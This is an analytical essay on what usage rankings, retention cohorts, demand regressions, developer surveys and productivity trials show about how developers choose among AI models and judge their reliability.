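A free offer can quickly increase a model's usage. In late October 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash was fourth on OpenRouter's weekly ranking with 12.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times its volume the week before. By the latest day in the data, it had fallen out of the daily top ten, so it processed less than 625 billion tokens that day, compared with a daily average of 1.8 trillion over the week. The paid version was ninth that day with 678 billion. The most likely explanation is that the free offer had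 ended or become more limited.

The paid version's tokens are better evidence of what users thought of the model, because those users found it worth the price. OpenRouter lists free versions separately, so readers can tell the two apart, but headlines about the top five models usually omit the distinction. Free versions also held two of the top ten places in early September.

A decision by the developers of one large app can have a similar effect. A model needed 5.19 trillion tokens to place tenth in the late-October weekly ranking, which is about 60 million agentic requests of average size. An app with 86,000 daily users who each set off 100 such requests a day would reach that total in a week. If its developers replaced one model with another, the new model could enter the top ten without any of the users having chosen it or noticed the change. The developers may have tested both models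 carefully, but their one judgment would count as much in the token total as the separate choices of thousands of people.

Many people also never change the model that an app starts with, so its usage partly reflects the app maker's choice. Some products use automatic routing, in which software picks a model for each task. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Vercel, Ramp, the coding tool Cursor and the data company Databricks have built in model routing. Patience (2026) notes in *Patience on AI* that Google's Gemini agent for work also picks the model itself. If a router sends easy questions to the cheapest model that can handle them, that model's usage grows because of a rule about price. The rule's designers may have measured quality before writing it, but users have not compared the models.

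Bundling, or selling several things for one price, can also change which model people use. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use Claude subscriptions to run outside tools such as OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The New Guard's newsletter *sam bought a megaphone* reported about 135,000 OpenClaw installations running on Claude subscriptions. Paying by the token instead would cost heavy users more than five times as much. Some of them may have switched to a cheaper model while still believing Claude was the best, and in usage data this would look the same as a loss of confidence in Claude.

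At work, the employer often chooses the tool. Uber's chief technology officer disclosed that the company's engineers used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in four months (quoted by 凤凰网). This is good evidence that the engineers preferred having Claude Code to working without it, but not that they preferred it to rival tools, which Uber may not have paid for.

Switching costs can keep even a buyer who is free to choose with a model she no longer thinks is best. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for model A, and model B would do the same work for $700. To switch, the company would have to rewrite its instructions for model B and recheck the results, which would take $6,000 of an engineer's time. At a saving of $300 a month, recovering that cost would take 20 months, and by then both models would probably be obsolete. It is reasonable for the company to stay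 with A, and its use continues to count toward A's usage share.

### What it means when users stay

A high token count can come from a free week or one app's decision, so continued use over several months looks like better evidence. Aubakirova and colleagues studied it by grouping users into cohorts by the month they first used a model, then counting how many were still active in later months.

Most cohorts shrank quickly, but about 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in month 5, far more than in later cohorts. A steady loss of about 17 percent of remaining users each month would leave the same share. For GPT-4o mini, only the cohort from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers.

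Aubakirova and colleagues call this the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. In their account, developers have jobs that no existing model can do, and they try each new model on them. When one succeeds, they build their systems around it and have little reason to leave. A cohort of developers that stays with a model would therefore indicate an advance in what models can do.

They found no cohort of Llama 4 Maverick users that stayed in large numbers, which supports the idea that usage data can reveal a model's weaknesses. Developers who tried the model for real work apparently agreed with the arena's voters, who had ranked its downloadable version far below the experimental one.

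The positive results are harder to interpret, because a model would keep its early users whether it did a job uniquely well or was just troublesome to replace. The Glass Slipper account includes both causes. Aubakirova and colleagues describe the users' systems as anchored to the model and expect "strong lock-in effects". The retention curves can't show how much of the 40 percent comes from each cause. The researchers also had no access to what people asked the models, so they couldn't check whether the jobs that stayed had been impossible before.

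The early cohorts may also have contained a different kind of user. People who try a model in its first month may be more likely to have a difficult job for it, while those who arrive four months later may only be curious, or may already be comparing it with a newer rival. Early users could then stay longer even if the model did nothing new. Aubakirova and colleagues also picked out the strong cohorts after seeing the curves for eight models. To test the theory properly, they would need to predict which new models will keep their early users, then check whether they do.

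Retention here also measures whether someone still uses a model, not how much they use it. A developer who moves 95 percent of her work to a rival but still sends the old model a few requests every month counts as retained. A user who stops for two months and then returns is counted again, which is why some of the retention curves rise.

Retention figures for a chatbot's website measure loyalty to the product, including its saved conversations and familiar layout, more than preference for any one model. Rijo reports that six-month retention among new users of Claude's site rose from 25 to 45 percent. Anthropic replaces the models behind the site every few months, so a person who stayed for half a year may have used several of them.

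Some DeepSeek users on OpenRouter left for a month or more and then returned. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. If so, their return is stronger evidence for DeepSeek than the loyalty of people who never left, because they had compared the models and gone to the trouble of switching twice. But they may also have come back because the price fell or a free offer elsewhere ended, or they may have stopped only because they had no work for a model.

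## How well do benchmark scores predict what people choose?

In early December 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still led OpenRouter's token ranking, with nearly 78 trillion tokens in a week. Claude Opus 5.5, which scores almost twice as high on the Intelligence Index, came fourth with less than a sixth as many tokens. Gaps like this have led some commentators to doubt that test scores have much to do with what people choose. In April, Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) described the relationship between benchmark rank and market share as "closer to anti-correlated" and concluded that the market was following price rather than quality.

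Codesota's own figures don't fit that conclusion very well. Over the four weeks before the analysis, Anthropic supplied about twice as many tokens as DeepSeek, even though its tokens cost $7.95 per million on average and DeepSeek's cost $0.30. If customers had cared only about price, Anthropic would have sold almost nothing at 26 times DeepSeek's price.

### Why ranks mislead

Better models usually cost more. Their quality attracts customers while their price puts them off, and a comparison of ranks shows only the net result. Similarly, a city's buses might carry ten times as many passengers as its taxis because they are cheaper, even if passengers find taxis more comfortable. To separate the effect of quality from that of price, we would need to know how much more developers would use a model if it scored higher and cost the same.

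Ranks also don't show how large each difference is. Two models can be one place apart in rankings by both benchmark score and price, even if their scores are nearly tied and one costs twenty times as much as the other.

The same problem affects comparisons of price with usage. Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two in 2025 and took this as a sign that many customers will pay extra for quality. But if expensive models tend to be better, their quality could hide much of the effect of their price. To separate the effects of price and quality, a researcher has to estimate them together.

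### A demand model, step by step

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used OpenRouter's weekly token counts to estimate what developers want. Their paper, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, dated December 2, is mainly about how fast a model loses its value as an investment, but they needed the estimate to explain that loss.

They start from the logit formula, in which a model's share is exp(its value) divided by a total that is the same for every option. Dividing one share by another cancels the total, and taking logarithms leaves the difference between the two values:

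ln(share of A/share of B) = a − b

In place of B they use a group made up of free versions, models without benchmark results and the many small models at the bottom of the ranking. They then split each paid model's value into parts:

ln(model's share/group's share) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other features + developer effect + week effect + error

A regression finds the values of θ (theta) and λ (lambda) that best fit 11,004 observations. Each observation is one paid version of a model in one week between February 2024 and May 2026.

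- Capability comes from Artificial Analysis's benchmark results. The firm has changed the scale of its index several times, so Zhang and colleagues used the individual tests and estimated one number per model, much as Epoch does. The unit is one standard deviation across the models with a price. The best model on sale improved by 1.03 units a year, so one unit is roughly a year of progress at the frontier.
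- Price is the developer's list price per token. Its logarithm makes a doubling count the same for cheap and expensive models.
- The other features are speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, whether it reasons at length before answering, and whether it is open-weight.
- The developer effect is a constant for each company. It covers anything that raises or lowers the use of all its models, such as a trusted name. The estimate of θ therefore comes from comparing Claude with Claude and Gemini with Gemini.
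- The week effect covers anything that changes the use of all paid models at once, such as a generous free offer.

### What a higher score is worth

The regression gives θ = 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation more capable than another from the same developer, at the same price, gets about 15 times as many tokens (exp(2.74) ≈ 15). Allowing for sampling error, the multiple could be from about 7 to 32. The price estimate, λ = 0.69, means that doubling a model's price reduces its tokens by 38 percent.

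Suppose that model A is half a standard deviation more capable than model B, costs twenty times as much and is otherwise similar.

effect of capability: 0.5 × 2.74 = 1.37

effect of price: 0.69 × ln(20) = 2.07

A's tokens relative to B's: exp(1.37 − 2.07) = 0.50

Model A costs twenty times as much per token as model B and gets half as many tokens, so it earns ten times the revenue. It ranks below B by tokens, but it would get four times as many tokens as B if they cost the same. With this capability gap, A would get more tokens than B at any price up to about seven times B's.

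### Is the estimated effect of price too small?

Nobody varied these prices at random. If expensive models have advantages that the regression doesn't measure, customers will seem to mind high prices less than they do, and λ will be too low. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by using DeepSeek's very cheap releases of January 2025 as a natural experiment. But when they applied the same method to 26 eight-week windows across the data, including that one, most of the estimates were similar. The method was therefore mainly measuring the effect of ordinary price differences between models, rather than the response to DeepSeek's releases.

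The estimate also implies, implausibly, that a developer should keep raising its price. When λ is below 1, a price increase always raises revenue, so doubling the price in the example would bring in 24 percent more.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, although it concerns the choice of host rather than the choice of model. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the model's quality can't explain why one host gets more use than another. When the researchers ignored which model each host was selling, a 10 percent higher price went with about 5 percent fewer tokens. When they compared hosts of the same model, it went with about 10 percent fewer, so differences in quality had hidden about half of the effect. Some of that 10 percent drop may come from OpenRouter's software, which often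 picks the host for the customer and takes price into account.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated λ in other ways. One estimate is based on what happened when developers changed the price of an existing version, allowing for customers who take weeks to react. Another is derived from profit margins, because a seller can charge a high margin only if its customers aren't very sensitive to price. The highest estimate, about 2, comes from how steeply prices rise with capability.

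A higher λ also requires a higher θ, since the regression still has to explain why so many developers pay for the better model. In the paper's alternative regressions on the same data, θ rises by about 0.15 for every 0.1 added to λ. The table uses this pattern to redo the example of models A and B:

| Basis of the estimate | λ | Matching θ | A's tokens relative to B's | A's revenue relative to B's |
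|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price differences between models | 0.69 | 2.7 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Changes to a version's own price | 0.87 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 6.6 |
| Profit margins | 1.39 | 3.8 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| How prices rise with capability | 2.0 | 4.7 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The estimates differ widely on how much extra developers will pay for a better model, so Model A could end up with anything from a comfortable lead in revenue to a small niche. But in all of the estimates, a better model sells far more than a worse one at the same price.

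Based on the same pattern, θ would fall to about 1.7 if the regression left out price. A version one standard deviation better than another from the same company would still get about five times as many tokens, despite usually costing more. The impression that better models get less use therefore probably comes from comparing different companies, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose prices are much further apart.

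Price per token is also an imperfect measure of what a task costs. At the same capability and price per token, a model that reasons at length is used for only about a seventh as many tokens as one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra tokens such a model needs for each task, which make the task more expensive.

### Scores, or something that comes with them?

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent on the Aider coding benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4 percent without its extended reasoning. Gemini was also cheaper, at $1.25 per million input tokens against $3. Yet *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that developers used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude might have qualities the benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. The comparison isn't quite fair to Gemini, because for part of the period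 OpenRouter offered only a free version of Gemini with strict usage limits.

The demand model handles a case like this with developer effects. If all of Anthropic's models get more use than their scores and prices predict, the regression adds a constant for Anthropic. The constant improves the fit but doesn't explain why developers choose Claude.

An unmeasured quality that differs between versions from the same company is a harder problem. Suppose that each new Claude scores higher than the last and is also less likely to abandon a long job. If developers upgrade because of the added reliability, the regression will show this as an effect of the higher scores, because it doesn't include a measure of reliability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reliability and skill with tools could affect θ in this way.

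They checked the estimate in several ways. Letting each developer's effect change every quarter raised θ slightly, to 2.88. This accounts for improvements in a company's service or reputation, but not for differences between two versions it sells in the same quarter. θ was 2.48 when they measured capability only with knowledge tests and 2.00 when they used only agentic tests. Both measures are noisier than the full set, which tends to lower the estimate. Using Epoch's index changed it by at most 11 percent. The result evidently doesn't depend on one set of tests, but reliability could rise along with scores on all of them.

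In another check, accounting for speed, context length and the other measured features raised θ from 2.57 to 2.69. Accounting for unmeasured features would therefore have to lower θ for the effect to disappear. This is reassuring only if reliability, which was not measured, is related to capability and use in the same way as the measured features, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

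This matters little to someone who only wants to forecast usage, because a score can predict use even when it is a proxy for something else. But the estimates are weaker evidence that developers value the particular skills benchmarks test.

### From programming to trivia

OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into twelve kinds of use, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate θ separately for each. The second column of figures below shows how many times more tokens a model gets if it is one standard deviation more capable at the same price. The last column shows how long a leading model takes to lose half its share of that use.

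| Use | θ | Effect on tokens | Weeks to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0 | × 21 | 9 |
| Role-play | 2.2 | × 9 | 29 |
| Technology | 2.1 | × 8 | 14 |
| Translation | 1.8 | × 6 | no loss measured |
| Legal | 1.5 | × 5 | 22 |
| Trivia | 0.5 | × 1.7 | 37 |

The standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.5, so only the estimates at the two extremes, programming and trivia, are clearly different from each other. The estimates for the ten uses between them are hard to distinguish, and the trivia estimate is compatible with no effect.

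Programmers may react more because weak models fail at their tasks and the failures are easy to see. When code doesn't run, a developer looks for a better model. θ may be low for trivia because the questions are so easy that cheap models answer them as well as expensive ones, or because the people asking don't notice wrong answers. The cheap model would be a sensible choice in the first case but not in the second, and token counts can't distinguish the two.

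Demirer and colleagues found a similar split in late 2025. The average Intelligence Index of the models in each use, weighted by tokens, was 51 for programming and 32 for translation. No model led in every use. Google's models were first in just over half of the twelve uses. Programmers had preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released the cheap Grok Code Fast 1.

Prices differed even more. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization (helping web pages rank higher on Google) and only $0.16 for legal work. Demirer and colleagues interpret such gaps as differences in what extra capability is worth to users. But mistakes probably matter at least as much in legal work as in web marketing. Legal users may be running cheap models over many documents, or they may have trouble seeing what a better model would add.

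The estimates of θ in the table use data from April 2024 to May 2025, when OpenRouter's published tables still listed every model for each use. For the platform as a whole, Zhang and colleagues estimate that θ fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in capability would have multiplied tokens by about 24 in the first period and 13 in the second. They suggest that scores explained less in the second period because most use had moved to a few leading models with similar capabilities. But the fall may not be real, because the standard error of the earlier estimate is 0.68, which is larger than the difference of 0.63.

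### How a model loses share without changing

A model's share of spending falls quickly, even though its trained parameters don't wear out and developers of closed models rarely change their prices after launch. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 versions that were in the most capable tenth of models on sale when they were released. Counting from the fourth week, to allow for a launch period, the typical version lost half its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty and 96 percent in a year.

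The demand model predicts a loss of about this size. If rivals improve and a model doesn't, its yearly loss in log share is θ times the rivals' yearly gain in capability, times one minus the model's own share:

2.74 × 1.03 × (1 − 0.016) = 2.78

A model would therefore keep exp(−2.78), or 6 percent, of its share after a year. A separate calculation that doesn't use θ puts the loss to other models at 2.56, which would leave 8 percent.

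The formula is less accurate for individual uses. The median ratio of measured to predicted loss is 1.02, but leading models lost share 38 percent faster than predicted in programming and 43 percent slower in health. In translation, the formula predicted that they would lose more than three quarters of their share in a year, but they lost none.

A version can also lose share while keeping most of its income. Total spending on the platform grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of the year had lost most of its share even though it was earning only 8 percent less than it had after launch.

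It is harder to show that rivals' releases cause the loss. A model's revenue share was on average 23 percent lower in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out than in the four weeks before, but it also fell by 21 percent in periods with no such release. Rivals release models so often that these periods are rare, and in many of them customers were probably still moving to models released a little earlier.

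Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which models gained the share that others lost. They estimated that newer models from rival companies took 84 percent of it and newer models from the same company took 14 percent. They assumed that models at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, stay equally attractive to customers. If that assumption is limited to models at least a year old, the rivals' portion falls to 53 percent. The estimate is also based on only 28 versions, so the exact split is uncertain.

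They also checked whether models lose share only because the apps that use them become less popular. In 277 apps, leading models lost share inside each app almost as fast as on the whole platform. Newer leading models typically became one of an app's ten most-used models within about a week of reaching OpenRouter. The apps' developers were evidently replacing models, at least for new work.

### What new releases displace

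The logit formula predicts that a new model will take share from all existing models in proportion to the share each already has. Fradkin examined daily usage around three releases in early 2025 and did not find this pattern. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, while use of DeepSeek's model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did not obviously change. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of revenue on the platform and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks.

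Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was a cheap, fast model without leading scores. It quickly overtook the models that Fradkin had picked as its likely competitors, but use of those models didn't fall. There was no visible drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out either. Fradkin interprets this to mean that Google's models brought new use to the platform. Demirer and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in the popular coding app Roo Code. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet kept to its earlier trend after the Grok model launched.

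These cases can be consistent with the finding that rivals take most of a model's lost share if the market is growing. Suppose two models process 100 billion tokens each, and a third arrives with 100 billion tokens of new work. The first two each drop from 50 to 33 percent of the total without losing any customers. Zhang and colleagues would count this as share lost to a rival, while Fradkin would call it market expansion. The case studies also cover only a few weeks around each launch, so the effect of a large app joining OpenRouter during that time could easily be mistaken for the effect of the new model.

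Developers who moved from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 had used both and apparently preferred the newer one, so that shift in market share is some evidence of quality. If Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly attracted new work, its growth is little evidence of how it compared with Claude, because its users may never have considered paying Claude's price.

### One main model and a few experiments

Popular apps on OpenRouter use many models. In April 2025, Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used in the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with substantial use of several others. Developers may be picking the best model for each task, or different users of the same app may each stick to a favorite.

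Data on individual firms support the second explanation. Demirer and colleagues studied records of how much each customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, used each model. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. But for most of these firms, a single model accounted for more than 90 percent of use. The researchers conclude that firms were mostly experimenting. Azure's main closed models at the time came from OpenAI and xAI, so the records can't show how many firms divided their work between, say, OpenAI and Anthropic.

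A token count can make choices look more frequent than they are. A firm that tests three models in March and sends a million requests to the winner by June has made one comparison. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model's share closes only about 12 percent of the remaining gap to its new level each week, so it takes about five and a half weeks to get halfway. Because a strong competitor appears almost every week, shares are always partly out of date.

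### Cheap open-weight models before and after 2026

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025 and found that, at the same Intelligence Index score, open-weight models were about 87 percent cheaper than closed ones, which they round to 90. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again put the difference at about 90 percent in the 2026 journal version.

With λ at 0.69, a model at a tenth of the price should get about five times as many tokens as an equally capable rival. But open-weight models had a minority of use throughout 2025. The working paper's introduction puts their share consistently below 30 percent, although its weekly data show a rise from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then a fall to 25 percent in December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real weaknesses in open-weight models, or that customers may value them less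 because of weaker brands, privacy worries and poorer support.

By November 2026, open-weight models accounted for nearly three quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter, though closed models still accounted for most of the spending. The best open-weight models had improved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the top open-weight model was three index points behind the closed leader, at 60 percent of the price. That 40 percent discount is much smaller than the average of 90 percent, so developers now have to pay a substantial price for the best open-weight model.

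Better scores explain only part of the shift to open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these models closed 0.36 standard deviations of the gap to the frontier between early 2024 and spring 2026. With θ at 2.74, this would multiply the ratio of their tokens to those of closed models by 2.7. But their share of tokens rose from 31 percent in December 2025 to 73 percent in November 2026, which multiplied that ratio by six in less than a year.

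Much of the rest probably comes from new kinds of use. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 182 trillion in the week of November 9, 2026. Closed models' tokens grew about thirteenfold, from 3.7 to 49 trillion a week, but their share fell because open-weight models' tokens grew about eightyfold. Most of the work open-weight models now do on OpenRouter didn't exist there a year earlier, and agents produce a lot of it.

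The change in share is therefore poor evidence that existing Claude or GPT customers came to prefer DeepSeek. It suggests that whatever held open-weight models back in 2025 matters less to the people running agents, at least at current prices. The data used to estimate θ and λ end in May 2026, before much of this growth, so the regression can't show whether those people care as much about capability as earlier customers did.

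## What do developers' reports and habits show about reliability?

A developer may pay twenty times as much for Claude as for DeepSeek because Claude can do harder jobs, or because it rarely fails on easy ones. The demand estimates from OpenRouter's data can't separate these reasons because they include no measure of reliability. A model is reliable if it does the same task correctly every time and, when it does fail, someone notices. Developers watch models succeed and fail all day, so their opinions and habits might provide a measure of reliability.

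### Ninety percent, eight times

Suppose an agent reconciles a shop's payments every night and does so correctly on 90 percent of nights. If the nights are independent, the probability of eight correct nights in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of eight correct nights in a row, the agent would have to succeed on 98.7 percent of nights.

An average score also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose agent A succeeds in 90 percent of runs on each of ten tasks, while agent B always succeeds on nine of the tasks and always fails on the tenth, so both average 90 percent. If each agent does every task eight times, A will on average succeed all eight times on only 43 percent of the tasks, compared with 90 percent for B. A's user also has to check every result, while B's user can learn which task always fails and do it herself.

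Researchers have begun to measure reliability separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of consistency over repeated runs: whether the agent gets the same result, whether it takes similar steps, and whether the time and cost stay similar. An agent that fails a task every time has perfectly consistent results, so consistency of results is useful only alongside the success rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 review, recommends repeating a task a set number of times and counting how often every run succeeds. A run counts as a success only if the agent also leaves files and records in the right state and causes no side effects.

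*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises testers to set a minimum for each of these measures before the runs begin, rather than combine them into one score. An agent that breaks the rules could make up for it in a weighted average by finishing more tasks, but it would still fail a separate minimum for following the rules.

Whether anyone notices a failure can matter more than how often failures happen. Suppose model A fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, each time with an error message that takes $2 of someone's time to handle. Model B fails in only 40, but 20 of those failures produce a plausible wrong result that costs $50 to fix later, while the other 20 produce a $2 error message like A's. A's failures cost $200 and B's cost $1,040, even though B succeeds more often.

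### Using a tool and trusting it

JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90 percent of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68 percent used them daily. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, by the developers' own estimates, agents wrote about 47 percent of their code, and that about 22 percent of developers had agents write more than four fifths of theirs. In another survey, of 7,258 web developers, AI wrote an average of 56 percent of the code, twice the 2025 figure, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026).

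Trust is much lower. In its annual survey, which received 30,903 responses, Stack Overflow (2026) asked developers how much they trust the output of AI tools at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
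| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Developers mostly use AI where they can check it. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent use it to write code in areas they already know, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Yet 73 percent of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day.

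It can be quite reasonable to use a tool every day without trusting it. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a function by hand. An agent can write it, and she can check the result, in 6 minutes altogether. If the agent fails, she writes the function herself. With a success rate of p, the job takes her on average

6 + 30(1 − p) minutes.

If a developer needs 30 minutes to do a job herself and 6 minutes to check an agent's attempt, an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time reduces her average time per job to 18 minutes, including redoing the failed jobs. She would save time at any success rate above 20 percent. If checking took 26 minutes, the agent would need to succeed about 87 percent of the time to be worth using. Heavy use is therefore much better evidence of reliability where mistakes are hard to find than where a developer can simply run a test.

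The main complaint in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about answers that are almost right, fits this explanation (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Nearly correct code takes more time to deal with than code that obviously fails, because someone has to read it closely to find the error. The Decoder reports that 87 percent of developers in the same survey worried about the accuracy of agents' output.

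Stack Overflow reports that trust in AI rose from 31 percent of respondents in 2025 to more than 87 percent in 2026, but most of that rise could come from the new answer options. In 2025, developers said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI output, and 46 percent distrusted it. The 2026 figure includes people who trust AI only when they can easily verify the output. A developer who checks every line could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and counted as trusting in 2026 without changing her mind. If we count only the people who trust AI for many tasks, the 2026 figure is 23 percent.

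### Who answers the surveys

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* points out that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Frequent visitors are therefore more likely to see it, but AI is changing who visits. In the 2026 survey, 64 percent said they now go to the site less for simple questions. Developers who ask an agent everything may never see the survey, which would make the respondents more skeptical of AI than developers in general. On the other hand, enthusiasts may be keener to answer questions about AI. The results don't show which effect is larger, and fewer than half of the respondents answered the question about trust.

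JetBrains does more to make its sample representative. It sets quotas for each region and weights the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. It adjusts for familiarity because JetBrains users may be more likely to respond, as it acknowledges in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025). However, weighting can't correct for traits that JetBrains doesn't measure, such as being tired of hearing about AI.

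Both companies also have something to sell. JetBrains offers its own AI coding tools. Stack Overflow licenses its archive to AI companies as verified knowledge, so it benefits if readers conclude that AI needs trustworthy sources.

Even a representative sample would show only what developers believe. On average, JetBrains' respondents estimated that agents wrote 47 percent of their code, and that they wrote 38 percent themselves with some AI assistance and 27 percent with none. These figures add up to 112 percent, which JetBrains attributes partly to the broad ranges people chose from. It also warns that self-reports may be inaccurate.

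### Developers against the clock

METR tested such beliefs in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks by 16 developers, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

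The slowdown result is out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and 4 percent less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the real gain is probably larger but considers the new data too unreliable to show by how much.

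Many developers no longer want to work without AI, which makes the time it saves hard to measure. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose ten tasks take an hour each without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If a developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 8 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

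These refusals are themselves a revealed preference. A developer who turns down paid work on her own project because she would have to do half of it without AI must value AI quite a lot. But she may value the easier work more than the time saved. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The refusals show only that developers prefer AI to no AI, not which model they find most reliable.

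In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

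METR (2026) made another estimate from records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that Claude Code sped up those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but treated this as an upper limit on the overall gain, because people pick tasks that suit the agent and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand.

None of these studies measured reliability, but the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt developers' impressions of it. The developers had recorded how long each task took and were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up. To judge reliability, they would have to remember how often an agent had failed over several weeks, and whether the agent or a vague request had caused each failure.

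### When a model seems to get worse

Developers often complain that a model they rely on has got worse. Many Claude users did in August and September 2025, and they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributed the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran its models. One sent some requests to servers with a different configuration. This affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

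Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A fault this rare is also hard to see in an average score. On a benchmark of 500 single-request tasks, a fault in 0.8 percent of requests would affect about four tasks and lower the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. If the model normally scores around 80 percent, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points from one set of 500 tasks to another. Users were more likely to notice the fault because they made far more requests. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

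Complaints can also increase when a model has not changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. It kept only the 1,260,967 votes between two unchanged models, meaning that the developer had fixed the version or the published weights had stayed the same. If people reject both answers from the same two models more often over time, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the way the site runs the models.

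For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period. Chen and colleagues also looked at fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. But in 2024, the stronger model won the same share of decided votes at the end as at the start. Voters still agreed about which model was better, but they had become harder to satisfy.

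Harder prompts explain little of the rise, as far as the data can show. It was still 1.63 points a month after an adjustment for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 points for easy English prompts with a single exchange. The records don't contain the prompts themselves, so some of the change could come from differences that the difficulty labels miss. A change in the kind of people who vote isn't the main explanation either. Among voters who returned over at least a month, rejections of the same models rose by 1.90 points a month. (Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so two people in one household could count as one voter.)

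The likely cause is that better models raised people's expectations. People might also have learned to read answers more closely and spot more mistakes, and we can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. The data end in August 2024, so we don't know whether standards have kept rising at that rate.

The timing of complaints can help distinguish a fault from a rising standard. A fault usually starts suddenly, affects one company's models and stops when engineers fix it, whereas rising standards affect every company's models gradually. Among the eighteen unchanged models that Arena's voters had judged most, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for seventeen of them. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other models, the average rise fell to 0.19 points. A drift of one or two points a month would not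 cause a sudden wave of complaints about Claude alone.

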